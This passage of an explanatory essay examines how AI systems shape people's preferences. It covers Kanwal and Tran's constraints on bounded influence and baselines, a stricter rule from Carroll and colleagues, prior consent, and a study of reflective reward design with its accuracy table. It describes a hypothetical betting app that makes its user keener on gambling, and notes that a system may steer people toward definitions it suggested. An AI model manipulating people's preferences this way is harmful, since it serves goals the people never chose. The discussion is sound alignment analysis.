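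Kanwal and Tran have other constraints that could rule out the app. One of them, *epistemic integrity*, requires that the beliefs behind a person's preferences not become less accurate on average. This rules out an app that lies about the odds, but not one that states them correctly and makes betting exciting.

Another constraint, *bounded influence*, limits how far the system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under some other policy, called the *baseline*. Suppose Max's interest in betting would have stayed at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the app raises it to 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 in four successive weeks. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the designers allow a total of 4, the app violates the constraint. There is also a limit on the gap in any single week. As defined, this limit caps only the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and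 Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The app could therefore reach the largest allowed gap in the first week.

The larger difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose Max already gambled heavily, at 8, and would have stayed there. A system that helped him get down to 3 would create a bigger gap than the app did, and the constraint would count against the system. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention doesn't work for cases such as addiction and discrimination. They suggest that in education the baseline might be what a human tutor would do. But a designer already needs some idea of which changes are improvements to choose a suitable baseline, and Kanwal and Tran say their framework leaves such choices open.

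A stricter rule would consider more than the final preferences. Kanwal and Tran discuss one from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Max's app fails this test, because when he bet once a month, he wouldn't have wanted it to turn him into a gambler. But Lena's reminders also fail, because in the third week she would have preferred silence. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real cases.

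A simpler difference between Lena and Max is that Lena asked for help with the cello before the assistant had influenced her, knew what the reminders were for, and could turn them off, whereas Max never asked anyone to make him keener on betting. So Lena's gratitude matches a judgement that the system didn't produce, while Max's matches only preferences the app gave him. Prior consent isn't a perfect test, since people sometimes agree to things that will keep them ignorant, and nobody can consent in advance to every way a long conversation may change them. But a designer can record what a person wanted before the system began to influence them, and treat approval that appears only afterwards as weak evidence.

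### Asking people to reflect before the system learns

An AI system can also help people form deliberated judgements, so it has less to predict. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a method for this with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. The participants watched simulated agents gather apples and garbage and judged whether one of the agents behaved respectfully. The agents moved on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to one agent.

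Each participant first judged a few varied examples and explained their judgements. A language model then listed features the participant might be relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied and could revise the earlier judgements. Next, the participant judged an example that was hard for the system to classify. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict that participant's judgements of new scenes. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes.

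In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. In both studies, Blair and colleagues compared their method with a similar one without the reflective conversation, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of each participant's judgements. The table gives the share of judgements each method predicted correctly. The figures for the first study average the results for respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

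| Method | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The reflective conversation improved the language model's predictions by 9 percentage points in the first study (*p* = .002) and 12 in the second (*p* = .05). The second study had only nine people, so its estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 27 points). The method needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. But on the car dilemmas, the ordinary networks did considerably better once they had 30 judgements from each person.

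The pooled network, a single network for everybody, did no better than guessing in the first study, where people disagreed a lot about what respect required. Participants used 12 features in all, and only one pair used exactly the same set. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, and the pooled network did nearly as well there as the separate networks. So a designer loses more accuracy by pooling people's judgements when those people disagree about what a value means.

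The conversations may have clarified what people already valued, given the model more information about them, or moved them towards definitions the model had suggested, and these figures don't show which. Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. Participants also labelled the test scenes after the conversation, so only the method that used the conversation had a record of what might have changed their minds. Blair and colleagues didn't ask them to judge the scenes again weeks later.

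A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could record each person's judgements before the conversation, give different people different lists of suggested features, and ask everyone again a month later. If people's definitions of respect mostly followed the list they were shown, the system would have been predicting answers it had suggested. If people rejected suggestions that didn't suit them and kept their definitions a month later, a designer would have better reason to rely on them.
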